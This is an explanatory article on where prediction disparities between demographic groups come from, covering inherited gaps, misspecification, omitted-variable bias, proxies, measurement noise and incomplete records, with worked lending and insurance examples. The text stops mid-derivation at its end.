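# Where Prediction Disparities Come From: Correlated Predictors and Misspecified Models

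## Two ways a model can produce a gap between groups

A prediction disparity is a systematic difference between a statistical model's predictions for different groups of people, such as Black and white loan applicants. Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use these models to estimate something they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will default, from facts they already have. Some disparities come from bad data, such as wrong records, a sample that leaves people out, or past decisions that were prejudiced. But a disparity can also appear when the data are accurate and representative and nobody intends to discriminate.

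A model's average predictions can differ between groups for two reasons. The inputs may differ (one group may earn less, for example), so that even a model that used them perfectly would give different averages. Or the model may be too simple for the real relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and so predict too high for one group and too low for the other. Both can happen at once, and the predictions alone do not show which is responsible. The distinction matters because a better-fitting model corrects the errors caused by an overly simple form but does not remove differences in the inputs.

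### A lending example

Suppose a bank wants to know how likely each applicant is to default. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. The predictors, X, are the inputs to the bank's model, such as income or credit history. The model, f, which the bank fits to past loans, turns those inputs into a prediction, f(X).

The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or a policy restricts unequal treatment. In American lending, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. In October 2026, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for eliminating or narrowing three of the regulation's protections. This account comes from Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which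 helps to represent the two organisations.

Gaps that arise without intent fall mainly under the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, trace it to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job and that the company's motive was irrelevant. The doctrine prohibits only unjustified disparities, so the source of a gap matters legally. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, as other agencies already had.

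Now some numbers. The bank's borrowers form two groups of equal size, A and B. Half of group A is at income level 2 and half at level 1, and all of group B is at level 0. The true risk of default is 10% at level 2 and 20% at levels 1 and 0. Group A therefore defaults at an average rate of 15% and group B at 20%, a difference in outcomes of 5.0 percentage points. (All differences below are group B minus group A.)

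### Average predictions, average errors and the size of errors

People who say that a model treats two groups differently may mean any of three quantities, and these need not move together.

The prediction gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. The mean error gap is the difference between their average errors, where an error is the prediction minus the outcome; it shows whom the model overestimates or underestimates. Simple arithmetic connects them:

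prediction gap = outcome gap + mean error gap

If the bank ignores income and assigns every applicant the population's average risk, 17.5%, the prediction gap is zero. But the model then overestimates group A's risk by 2.5 points and underestimates group B's by 2.5, so the mean error gap is −5.0. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) makes the same point about linear models, that any difference between groups the model fails to explain ends up in its errors. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners, calls the model's group gap minus the gap in the data "bias amplification". Measured on average predictions, this is the mean error gap.

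The third quantity is the difference between groups in the size or frequency of errors. Large errors in opposite directions can average to zero, so size needs its own measure. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses mean squared error for numerical predictions and the false positive and false negative rates for yes-or-no predictions. It then splits the group difference into noise, which is error no model can remove; bias, which is error from the model's form; and variance, which is error from the chance selection of the training sample.

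Even a flawless model can produce this kind of gap. If the bank assigned every applicant their true risk, the mean squared error would be 0.125 in group A and 0.160 in group B, because defaults are harder to predict at a risk of 20% than at 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that accurate scores generally produce unequal error rates when the groups' risks follow different distributions. They therefore regard unequal error rates as poor evidence that a model is discriminatory.

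The gap in decisions can differ from the gap in scores. A bank usually approves everyone below some cut-off, which can widen a small gap or hide a large one. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones, and fits a model with sex as the only input. The best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, so a 2-point gap in scores becomes a 100-point gap in decisions. The two-part split derived below applies to scores, before any cut-off.

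### What "without human error" assumes

The two mechanisms are easiest to study when the data are sound. In *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021) study a bank that scores loan applicants. They assume that the training data represent the true distribution of predictors and outcomes, with no sampling bias or labelling error, and they examine only the score, not how the bank uses it. If we also assume that nobody intends to disadvantage a group, any remaining gap must come from the predictors, the model or chance.

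Real data often fall short of this. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrests used as a record of crime. If police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, a model trained on arrests overstates the risk of the group arrested at the higher rate. Lenders have a sampling problem because they can observe default only among people who received a loan.

The assumption is also narrower than it sounds, because accurate data can record an unjust past. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term historical bias for harm that arises even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled, and distinguishes it from representation and measurement bias. One of its examples is an image search for "CEO". Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and a search engine that reproduced this share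 would be statistically correct but might still reinforce a stereotype. In the lending example, group B may be at income level 0 because employers discriminated against its members or their parents. The bank's records would still be correct and the 5-point difference in default would be real, but the bank could not decide from the statistics alone whether to act on it.

### Splitting the prediction gap

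The split rests on a benchmark. The best possible predictor, m(X) = E[Y|X], is the average outcome among people with the same predictors. In the example it equals 10% at level 2 and 20% at levels 1 and 0. No other function of the same predictors has a lower mean squared error, because for any competitor g

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²]

and the last term is never negative. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, build on this benchmark without assuming that any model is true. For them an outcome consists of the best straight-line prediction, plus the distance from that line to m(X), plus noise.

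For any model f, write f(X) = m(X) + [f(X) − m(X)]. Average both sides within each group and subtract group A's average from group B's:

E[f(X) | group B] − E[f(X) | group A]
= {E[m(X) | group B] − E[m(X) | group A]}
+ {E[f(X) − m(X) | group B] − E[f(X) − m(X) | group A]}

The left-hand side is the prediction gap. The first pair of braces contains the inherited gap, which the best possible predictor would also show. The second contains the misspecification gap, which arises when the model's average deviation from that predictor differs between the two groups. Misspecification is a mismatch between the form of the model and the true relationship, and more data does not remove it.

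This is an identity, so it holds for every model, even if f is nonlinear or the groups differ in size. For the same reason, it does not establish causes. A model may depart from m because its form is too simple or because its designers fitted it to too few loans.

*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar split, dividing a prediction gap into differences in base rates (the groups' true average outcomes), in measurement error and in estimation error. When the labels are accurate, the measurement term is zero, and the prediction gap equals the outcome gap plus the mean error gap. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Gans, 2025) restates the result and concludes that better algorithms and better data can correct everything except the base-rate difference. This is true for a model built for accuracy. A bank can always force the gap to zero,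 as the flat 17.5% does, but if the groups' true average risks differ, its predictions will be wrong on average for at least one group.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, also separate what is inherent in the data distribution from what model developers add. But they do so by measuring how accurate a model could be under a fairness constraint, and how far an actual model falls short of that limit.

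### A straight line through three income levels

Suppose the bank fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest mean squared error. Assume it has enough loans for chance to play no part. The average income level is 0.75 and the average risk is 17.5%. The slope is the covariance of income and default divided by the variance of income, −0.03125 / 0.6875, or about −4.5 percentage points per income level. The line passes through the point where income and risk are both average, so the predicted risk at level 0 is 20.9%.

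| Income level | Borrowers | True risk | Line's prediction | Prediction minus true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | half of group A | 10% | 11.8% | +1.8 |
| 1 | half of group A | 20% | 16.4% | −3.6 |
| 0 | all of group B | 20% | 20.9% | +0.9 |

True risk is flat between levels 0 and 1 and then drops. A line can only fall at a constant rate, so it runs too low in the middle and too high at both ends. Everyone in the middle belongs to group A. The line therefore predicts an average risk of 14.1% for group A, whose true average is 15%, and 20.9% for group B, whose true average is 20%. The prediction gap is 6.8 points, of which 5.0 are inherited from the true difference in risk and 1.8 come from using a straight line.

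The average errors, −0.9 and +0.9, cancel over the whole population because a least-squares line with an intercept always has an average error of zero over the population it was fitted to. If it underestimates one of two groups, it must overestimate the other. Fu and colleagues note that for groups of equal size the two errors are equal and opposite. When the groups differ in size, the smaller one has the larger error. For example, if group B made up four-fifths of the borrowers, a refitted line would overestimate it by only 0.2 points and underestimate group A by 1.0.

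The misfit is hard to detect from overall accuracy. The line's mean squared error is 0.1430, about 0.3% higher than the best possible predictor's 0.1425. Yet the misfit accounts for more than a quarter of the prediction gap. It also gives equally risky people different predictions. Borrowers at levels 0 and 1 all default at a rate of 20%, but the line's prediction is 4.5 percentage points lower for those at level 1, who are all in group A.

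A flexible model, such as a random forest, can represent curves and interactions that a simpler model, such as a linear regression, cannot. Given enough data, it reproduces the true risk at each level, so the 1.8 points disappear and the 5.0 remain. Despite the 5-point gap, its predictions are calibrated within groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For example, people with a score of 20% default at a rate of 20% in both group A and group B.

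| | Same risk for everyone | Straight line | Free to bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, group A | 17.5% | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| Average prediction, group B | 17.5% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| Prediction gap (points) | 0.0 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean error gap (points) | −5.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Gap in mean squared error | 0.0325 | 0.0343 | 0.0350 |

Whether the flexible model reduces disparity here depends on which disparity is measured. Compared with the line, it narrows the prediction gap and closes the mean error gap, but it slightly widens the gap in error size (last row), because most of the improvement goes to group A, whose errors were already smaller.

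A more flexible model can also widen the prediction gap. Suppose the true risk at level 1 is 10% instead of 20%, and nothing else changes. The inherited gap is now 10.0 points, but the best straight line shows a gap of only 8.2 points, because this time it overestimates risk for group A and underestimates it for group B. The misspecification gap is therefore −1.8 points, and a bank that replaced the line with a flexible model would widen its prediction gap.

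Cut-offs magnify these differences. Suppose the bank, facing the original risks, lends to anyone with a predicted risk below 18%. It approves all of group A and none of group B if it uses the line, and half of group A and none of group B if it uses the flexible model. At a cut-off of 20.5%, it approves everyone with the flexible model but still rejects all of group B with the line.

### Small samples and the choice of predictors

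A finite sample adds a third, random part to the prediction gap, because the model a bank fits differs from the one it would fit with unlimited data. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans in the proportions of the example and estimates the risk at each level by the default rate it observes there. This method has no misspecification, but its prediction gap still varies around 5.0 from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. That is more than the whole contribution of the straight line. With 100,000 loans, the standard deviation falls to 0.24 points.

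A representative sample does not remove this problem. Suresh and Guttag observe that a group that is 5% of the population will also be about 5% of a representative sample, and that a model may well be less reliable for that group. The part of the gap due to limited data also need not average out to zero over repeated samples. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), which concerns models that estimate how much a treatment helps different people, reports systematic group errors in simulations even when the model is correctly specified. It points to regularisation, which penalises complicated fits, and to differences in group size and in how noisy each group's data are.

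The inherited gap depends on which predictors the bank supplies, because m depends on them. With income, the best possible predictor has a gap of 5.0 points. Without income or any other predictor, the best the bank can do is predict 17.5% for everyone, so the inherited gap is zero. Fu and colleagues would count the missing income variable as a form of misspecification. It seems more useful to treat it as a change in the benchmark, since the remedy is to collect another variable, and a more flexible model would not make up for its absence.

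Even the benchmark can be systematically wrong about a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women typically commit fewer future violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that leaves out sex tends to overestimate women's risk, however well it uses criminal history. In general, the mean error gap equals the misspecification gap plus any difference between the inherited gap and the outcome gap. The two error measures agree in the lending example only because group membership doesn't help predict risk once the bank knows income.

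Coarse predictors can do less visible harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by district.

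When group and outcome are correlated, a model needs some information about the group to predict well. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that forcing this information out can create new biases. A proxy is a predictor, or combination of predictors, that carries such information. Income is a perfect proxy in the lending example, since everybody at level 0 belongs to group B and nobody else does. A flexible model would therefore make the same predictions whether default depends on income alone or partly on group membership itself, and better fit cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the model would be triangulating, which means using permitted predictors to recover the effect of an excluded protected attribute.

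## How correlation between group and predictors produces gaps: the theory

When a protected attribute is correlated with the predictors, a model can produce a gap in three ways. The groups may differ only in their predictors, as in the lending example. The attribute may also affect the outcome directly, and a model that omits it then shifts part of its effect onto the predictors. Or the predictors may be noisy measures of what drives the outcome, which pulls predictions toward the overall average and away from each group's own average.

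Suppose an insurer predicts each driver's yearly claims, y, from an index, x, of how much the person drives. Half of its customers are women (g = 0) and half are men (g = 1). The index is normally distributed within each sex, with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for women and 1 for men. Differences in this example are the value for men minus the value for women.

### Groups that differ only in their predictors

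Suppose expected claims depend only on driving, so y = x. Men's expected claims then average 1 unit more because men drive more, and any accurate model predicts this gap.

This kind of gap involves no systematic error about either group, because a model that predicts expected claims correctly at every value of x also gets the average right for each sex. Fu and colleagues find that correlation between group and predictors alone creates no gap in mean error. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) treats a statistical model like this as free of discrimination, because the price is the same whether or not it takes the protected attribute into account.

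### A group effect that the model leaves out

Now let sex matter as well:

y = bx + cg

An insurer that may not use sex regresses y on x alone. The least-squares slope is Cov(x, y) / Var(x), and substituting the equation for y gives

slope = b + c · Cov(x, g) / Var(x)

Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It vanishes only if sex has no effect on claims or no correlation with driving.

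Let b = c = 1, so that each point on the index adds 1 to expected claims and being a man adds another 1. The covariance of x and g is 0.25. The variance of x is 1.25, of which 1 comes from variation within each sex and 0.25 from the difference between the two means. The slope is therefore 1 + 0.25/1.25 = 1.2. Men's index is 1 point higher on average, so the predicted gap is 1.2. The true gap is 2, half of it from driving and half from sex itself.

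The model's predictions are too high for women, averaging 0.4 when the true average is 0, and too low for men, averaging 1.6 when the true average is 2. It overpredicts most for women who drive a lot. A woman with the average man's index has expected claims of 1, but the model predicts 1.6 because it uses heavy driving partly as a sign that the driver is a man.

Any accurate model without access to sex does something similar. The best possible predictor is a weighted average of what women and men with a given index cost:

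E[y | x] = E[y | x, woman] · P(woman | x) + E[y | x, man] · P(man | x)

In the example this equals x + P(man | x). *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out that every price that simply leaves out the protected attribute depends on an implicit inference about it. That paper builds on a proposal by Lindholm and colleagues to replace P(man | x) with a fixed proportion, such as men's share of all customers. The price then becomes x + 0.5, and only the gap due to driving remains. The insurer still needs data on sex because it must estimate women's and men's expected claims separately before averaging them.

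| Model | Average, women | Average, men | Prediction gap | Mean error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in x | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Best possible predictor from x | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Line in x with sex included | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Sex effect averaged out (x + 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Averaging out the sex effect gives the smallest prediction gap and the largest mean error gap.

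### Triangulation

The extra 0.2 in the slope comes from triangulation, in which the model uses driving to recover part of the effect of sex. An algorithm trained only for accuracy will do this whenever doing so lowers the error. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), machine learning models often reconstruct the forbidden attribute from neutral features.

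How much of the group effect a model recovers depends on how well the predictors identify the group. For a straight line, the recovered share equals the squared correlation between x and g, which is 0.2 in the example. For the best possible model, the share is the variance of P(g = 1 | x) divided by the variance of g. This share is never smaller than the line's, because an unrestricted curve can fit the probability of being a man at least as closely as a line can.

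With the driving index, the best possible predictor recovers only slightly more of the sex effect than the linear regression does (20.4% versus 20%), because the probability of being a man rises almost in a straight line over the range where most drivers lie. The difference can be much larger in other data. Suppose the insurer has two independent yes-or-no predictors, each split evenly, and men are exactly the customers whose two answers match. Neither answer alone helps predict sex, so a linear regression on the two recovers none of the sex effect, while a model that can represent their interaction recovers all of it. If being a man adds 1 to expected claims and the answers themselves have no effect, switching to the flexible model widens the prediction gap from 0 to 1 and closes a mean error gap of −1.

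*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a similar example in which the protected attribute is the product of two predictors. It also shows that a more powerful algorithm is not always more likely to use a particular predictor as a proxy. If a third predictor is a noisy copy of the product, a linear model may rely on it, while a more flexible model can compute the exact product from the first two.

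Adding predictors has much the same effect as adding flexibility. In a linear regression with several predictors, the recovered share is the R² from regressing g on all of them, which never falls when predictors are added. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites a finding by the legal scholar Talia Gillis that the variables in US mortgage disclosure data are collectively "more predictive of race than zip code". *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) warns that minorities may not share equally in the accuracy gains from machine learning, because of triangulation. Economists have tried to estimate how much triangulation matters in practice for US mortgages.

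Triangulation moves the prediction gap toward the true gap, so it can narrow the prediction gap as well as widen it. If being a man lowered expected claims by 1 instead of raising them, this effect would cancel that of men's heavier driving, and the true gap would be zero. The straight line would have a slope of 0.8 and a predicted gap of 0.8, and a model that recovered more of the sex effect would narrow that gap.

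A small gap can also conceal triangulation. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that learns to imitate human reviewers of job applications. The reviewers score degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. The model is given only the degree. Because 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, its most accurate predictions are 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's predictions, but the model marks down everyone with a statistics degree, including men.

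### Equal noise in everyone's data

A model can misjudge groups even if group membership has no effect on the outcome, the labels are correct and data are unlimited. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that adding random noise from the same distribution to everyone's predictors is enough to cause this. In the paper's setup, the outcome is an exact linear function of a person's true features, y = βᵀz + α, but the model is given only x = z + u, where u is zero-mean noise independent of everything else. For example, z could be a student's knowledge and x their exam result.

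With a single feature, the least-squares slope is

β · Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

so noise flattens it. This is known as attenuation bias. A very high exam score is probably due in part to luck, and the best linear guess about the person's knowledge lies closer to the average. That correction is right for the population as a whole, but it pulls everyone toward the overall mean, which is neither group's own mean. The model therefore overestimates the group with lower outcomes and underestimates the group with higher ones.

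For any number of features, the gap between the groups' average residuals is

|(Λβ)ᵀ Δμ|, where Λ = (Σz + Σu)⁻¹ Σu

Here Δμ is the difference between the groups' mean true features, and Σz and Σu are the covariance matrices of the true features and the noise. A residual is the outcome minus the prediction, so the formula gives the size of the mean error gap. The gap is zero if there is no noise or if the groups have the same means.

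In the paper's one-dimensional example, y = z. The true feature z has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in one group and mean 4 and variance 1 in the other, and the noise has variance 1. The fitted slope is 8/11 and the intercept is 6/11, so the gap between the groups' average errors is (3/11) × 3 = 9/11, or about 0.82. These results require the lower-mean group to be twice as large as the other, but the paper gives the sizes the other way round. With the sizes as printed, the gap would be 18/23, or about 0.78. Using the fitted values above, the model predicts an average of 1.27 for the lower-mean group instead of 1, and 3.45 for the higher-mean group instead of 4. The average predictions therefore differ by 2.18, while the true means differ by 3.

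Noise in effect turns a difference in composition into an omitted group effect. Group membership adds nothing to a prediction based on a person's true features, but it adds a good deal to one based on a noisy score, because a score of 2.5 probably reflects bad luck for a member of the higher-scoring group and good luck for a member of the lower-scoring one. In this example, a regression that includes the group has a slope of 0.4 on x and a coefficient of 1.8 on the group. Cov(x, g) / Var(x) is 2/11, so the omitted-effect formula gives 0.4 + 1.8 × 2/11 = 8/11, the same slope that noise alone produced.

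A flexible model can therefore reduce the mean error gap by inferring group membership from the features. If the features and noise are normally distributed, the best possible predictor from x narrows the error gap from 0.82 to about 0.65 and widens the prediction gap from 2.18 to about 2.35. Narrowing the error gap further would require better measurements or group membership as an input.

Khani and Liang show that the gap in squared error grows with the difference between the groups' variances and, when the model is not given group membership, with the difference in their sizes. A minority can therefore have larger errors just because the fitted line lies closer to the majority.

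### Adding noise to three real datasets

Khani and Liang tested these predictions on three public datasets:

- Communities and Crime: crime rates in 1,994 US communities, which they grouped by race. The data come from 1990 and 1995.
- Law School: final grades of 20,798 law students who enrolled in 1991, grouped once by race and once by sex.
- Students: final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary school students in 2005–06, grouped by sex.

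They fitted linear regressions with and without the group and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. They degraded the predictors either by adding equal noise to all of them or by removing them one after another.

When the model excluded group membership, the gap in average residuals grew with noise in every comparison except law students by sex, where the two groups already had similar means. When the model included group membership, the gap stayed at zero. The coefficient on group membership rose with noise wherever the groups' means differed. This matches the theory, which predicts that the model relies more on group membership when the other predictors are less informative.

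The gap in squared error grew in the crime data. Among law students grouped by race, 86% of whom were white, it grew only when the model was not given their race. It did not grow in either comparison by sex, where the groups had similar sizes and variances.

None of these datasets satisfies the theory's assumptions. Their relationships are not exactly linear, and some predictors may be less informative for one group. The experiments show that adding noise widens gaps as predicted, but they cannot show how much of the original gaps came from noise already in the data.

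### Deleting or including the protected attribute

Deleting the protected attribute removes none of these gaps. If the groups differ only in composition, the model was not using the attribute. If the attribute has its own effect, deleting it causes the model to attribute that effect to the predictors. If the predictors are noisy, deleting the attribute removes the information that would have corrected the error.

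Legal scholars call part of this problem "redundant encodings", Barocas and Selbst's term for data in which other variables happen to encode membership of a protected class. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates it with a bank whose training data include postcodes but not skin colour. Removing the postcodes too may not be a good solution, because such variables often carry information relevant to the decision.

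Including the attribute closes the mean error gap, at least for a least-squares regression on the data it was fitted to. The regression can give each group its own intercept, so each group's errors average zero. But people from different groups who have the same true features then get different predictions on average. In Khani and Liang's example, two people from different groups both have a true feature of 2.5. Without the group, the model predicts 2.36 for each of them on average. With it, the average prediction is 1.6 for the member of the lower-mean group and 3.4 for the other. Khani and Liang call a difference like this, between people with the same true features, counterfactual loss discrepancy. Here it equals the coefficient on the group, 1.8.

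Including the group attribute can also make a model keep predicting a difference between groups after that difference has disappeared. If the groups' true means become equal, a linear model that ignores the group immediately has no mean error gap, but a model that uses the group continues to apply the adjustment it learned earlier. Khani and Liang show that as this model retrains on a growing mixture of old and new data, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of new batches.

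These results concern predictions that take effect directly. When a person makes the final decision, leaving the attribute out of the prediction may increase disparities. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows this in a model where the decision-maker overestimates the difference between groups and a group-blind prediction does not correct that belief.

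### Disparities that are absent from the labels

Noise that affects one group more than the other can create a disparity in predictions even when the groups' outcomes don't differ. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness. They measure it as the absolute gap in predictions minus the absolute gap in labels, and ask when this difference is positive for the best predictor under a given loss function.

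In their example, a music school uses an entrance test to predict who will pass the final test. Men and women are equally talented, but the entrance test is slightly biased. All talented men pass it, while only 90% of talented women do. The most accurate predictor that sees only the entrance result gives applicants who passed the entrance test about a 0.90 probability of passing the final test, and those who failed it about 0.10. Since fewer women pass the entrance test, their average prediction is 0.04 lower than men's, even though men and women pass the final test at the same rate.

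If the model also knows each student's sex, the 0.04 gap disappears. The prediction for a woman who failed the entrance test rises from 0.10 to 0.14, because her failure is weaker evidence that she lacks talent. The prediction for a woman who passed falls from 0.905 to 0.903. Ashurst and colleagues concede that talented women who passed may consider this unfair.

Their general result depends on the loss function. For losses such as mean squared error and cross-entropy, which reward a model for predicting the average outcome, an optimal predictor has reason to introduce a disparity only if three conditions hold:

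- A predictor that is useful for the task depends statistically on the protected attribute.
- The attribute is not itself an input.
- The attribute would still help to predict the outcome once the model knows the other inputs.

Making the attribute an input is therefore guaranteed to remove the incentive, except under a loss that counts only right and wrong yes-or-no answers. Such a loss magnifies small differences, as a cut-off does. Ashurst and colleagues consider a hiring test that 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, where 80% of the men studied mathematics and 80% of the women studied statistics. The best yes-or-no model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between men and women is 0.012 in actual pass rates but 0.6 in predicted ones, so the model introduces 0.588 of the predicted gap.

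These conditions make a disparity possible but do not guarantee one. The researchers generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the conditions for losses like squared error, and 16% of them had an introduced disparity above 0.01. Among another 1,000 that met the weaker conditions for yes-or-no answers, 20% did. Random models may not resemble real data, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. The theory also assumes an optimal predictor, so it does not cover misspecification.

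### Records that are less complete for one group

Government records are a common case of unequal measurement. In the United States, agencies can often see the medical history of people with public insurance but not of people with private insurance. A privately insured person who has seen a psychiatrist ten times may be recorded as having zero visits, just like someone who has never seen one. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how this affects models that select the people at highest risk.

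Missing entries affect both training and prediction. During training, they shrink the coefficient on the incomplete predictor toward zero and shift weight to complete predictors that correlate with it. When the model is in use, they lower or raise the predictions for people with incomplete records. Correcting only the training problem may not help. In one experiment, training only on records without zeros recovered the correct coefficients, but the disparity grew because the model still treated zeros that stood for missing entries as real values when it made predictions.

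In theory, the group with less complete records can be selected too often or too rarely. To isolate the effect of the records, Akpinar and colleagues assume that true features follow the same normal distribution in each group and that one predictor is incomplete. If all predictors raise the risk and the incomplete one is not negatively correlated with the others, a high cut-off selects too few people from the group with less complete records. If the correlations are negative enough, it can select too many.

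In most of the experiments, too few people were selected from the group with missing data. Using 2018 census data from California, the researchers erased up to 90% of one group's entries for education or working hours, then selected the people with the highest predicted incomes. The more entries they erased, the more underrepresented the group was. The same happened when they erased prior convictions in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida from 2013 and 2014. In both cases the outcomes were partly synthetic, because the researchers generated them from a linear model.

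They also worked with real outcomes, using a US county's birth records to predict which newborns child protective services would later remove from their families. When they erased the behavioural health data of mothers who were not on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The true effect of incomplete records may be larger, because the county's original data probably already lacked much of this information.

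Dropping the incomplete predictors did not reliably fix the disparities. In the birth data, it reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families, and it increased the selection of Black families when the overall selection rate was below about 7%. In the census data, a model without working hours selected too many women because it could no longer adjust for the difference in average hours (35 a week for women, 40 for men). Another correction did better on the COMPAS data, with little or no loss of accuracy. It estimates how much is missing in each group and adjusts both training and prediction.

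### What makes a predictor a proxy

Researchers agree that a ZIP code can be a proxy for race but disagree about what makes it one. Tschantz compares the definitions and concludes that none is clearly correct. Two elements recur in them. The first is capacity, which is how accurately a predictor or combination of predictors can recreate the protected attribute. The second is proxy use, which means that the model's predictions depend on that predictor or combination. One way to test for use is to change the predictor while holding the other inputs fixed and see whether any prediction changes. Another is to let the other inputs respond to the change, though the effects of these changes on the prediction may then cancel out.

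A definition of a proxy based only on capacity and use is still too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test that predicts sickle cell anaemia. The result is correlated with race, but the model relies on it because the gene causes the disease. Prince and Schwarcz, two legal scholars whose definition Tschantz discusses, therefore require that the predictor be useful *because* it is linked to the protected attribute. By this standard, the driving index is not a proxy when claims depend on driving alone. When claims also depend on sex, 0.2 of the index's slope of 1.2 is due to proxying.

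The Federal Reserve's definition is stricter and counts a predictor as a proxy only if all its predictive power comes from its association with the group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that the same predictor can then be a proxy in one task and not in another, and that the definition ignores how strongly the predictor is related to the group overall. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, instead judges a predictor by the range of values that most strongly indicates membership of a group. A yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for only a few people, all in one group, may have a low overall correlation with the group, but a flexible model can still single those people out. Sharma argues that the cut-off should depend on the group's size. To reach a 95% probability of membership, a predictor must multiply the odds of membership by 19 if the group is half of the population,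 and by about 614 if it is 3%.

Sharma's test examines predictors one at a time, so it misses combinations like the two matching answers in the insurance example. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well all the predictors together identify the group. In its experiments on seven public datasets, some from the 1990s or earlier, proxies did the most damage when the labels were also biased. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025) examines single decisions. It counts an explanation as proxy discrimination if the explanation does not mention the protected attribute but applies only to people with the same value of that attribute.

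A more direct test follows from the omitted-effect formula. An auditor fits the model with and without the protected attribute and checks whether the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 Federal Trade Commission report on car insurance, which said such a variable may act "in whole or in part as a statistical 'proxy'". A longer version of *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) quotes the passage. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes the same test as a way to meet the New York insurance regulator's requirement that insurers show their variables are not unlawful proxies.

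The test can mislead when two predictors are almost interchangeable, because some regression methods divide the weight between them arbitrarily, so the coefficient may change for reasons unrelated to proxying. Many flexible models have no single coefficient to compare. Measurement noise can also change the coefficient. In Khani and Liang's example, adding the group lowers the slope on x from 0.73 to 0.40, although the group has no effect on the outcome. An auditor who saw only this change could not tell whether the group affected the outcome or x was a poor measurement.

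Even a perfect test would not determine which proxies a lender may use. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that a ZIP code may stand in for race and also contain legitimate information. Excluding it can bias a study of discrimination as well as a lending model. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) found no clear legal test in American law and proposed comparing decision tools and preferring the one with the weakest total proxy power. This is simple to apply when the tools perform equally well. When their results are comparable but not identical, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power as courts and developers learn more about it.

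## How a model that is too simple produces gaps: the theory

In the income example, the straight line's predictions were right on average for the whole population but wrong on average for both groups. This can happen because least squares, the usual fitting method, makes errors cancel across the population but not necessarily within each group.

### Why errors cancel overall but not within groups

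A straight line predicts a + bx. At the values of a and b that minimise E[(y − a − bx)²], the derivative with respect to each of them is zero, which gives two conditions:

E[y − a − bx] = 0

E[x(y − a − bx)] = 0

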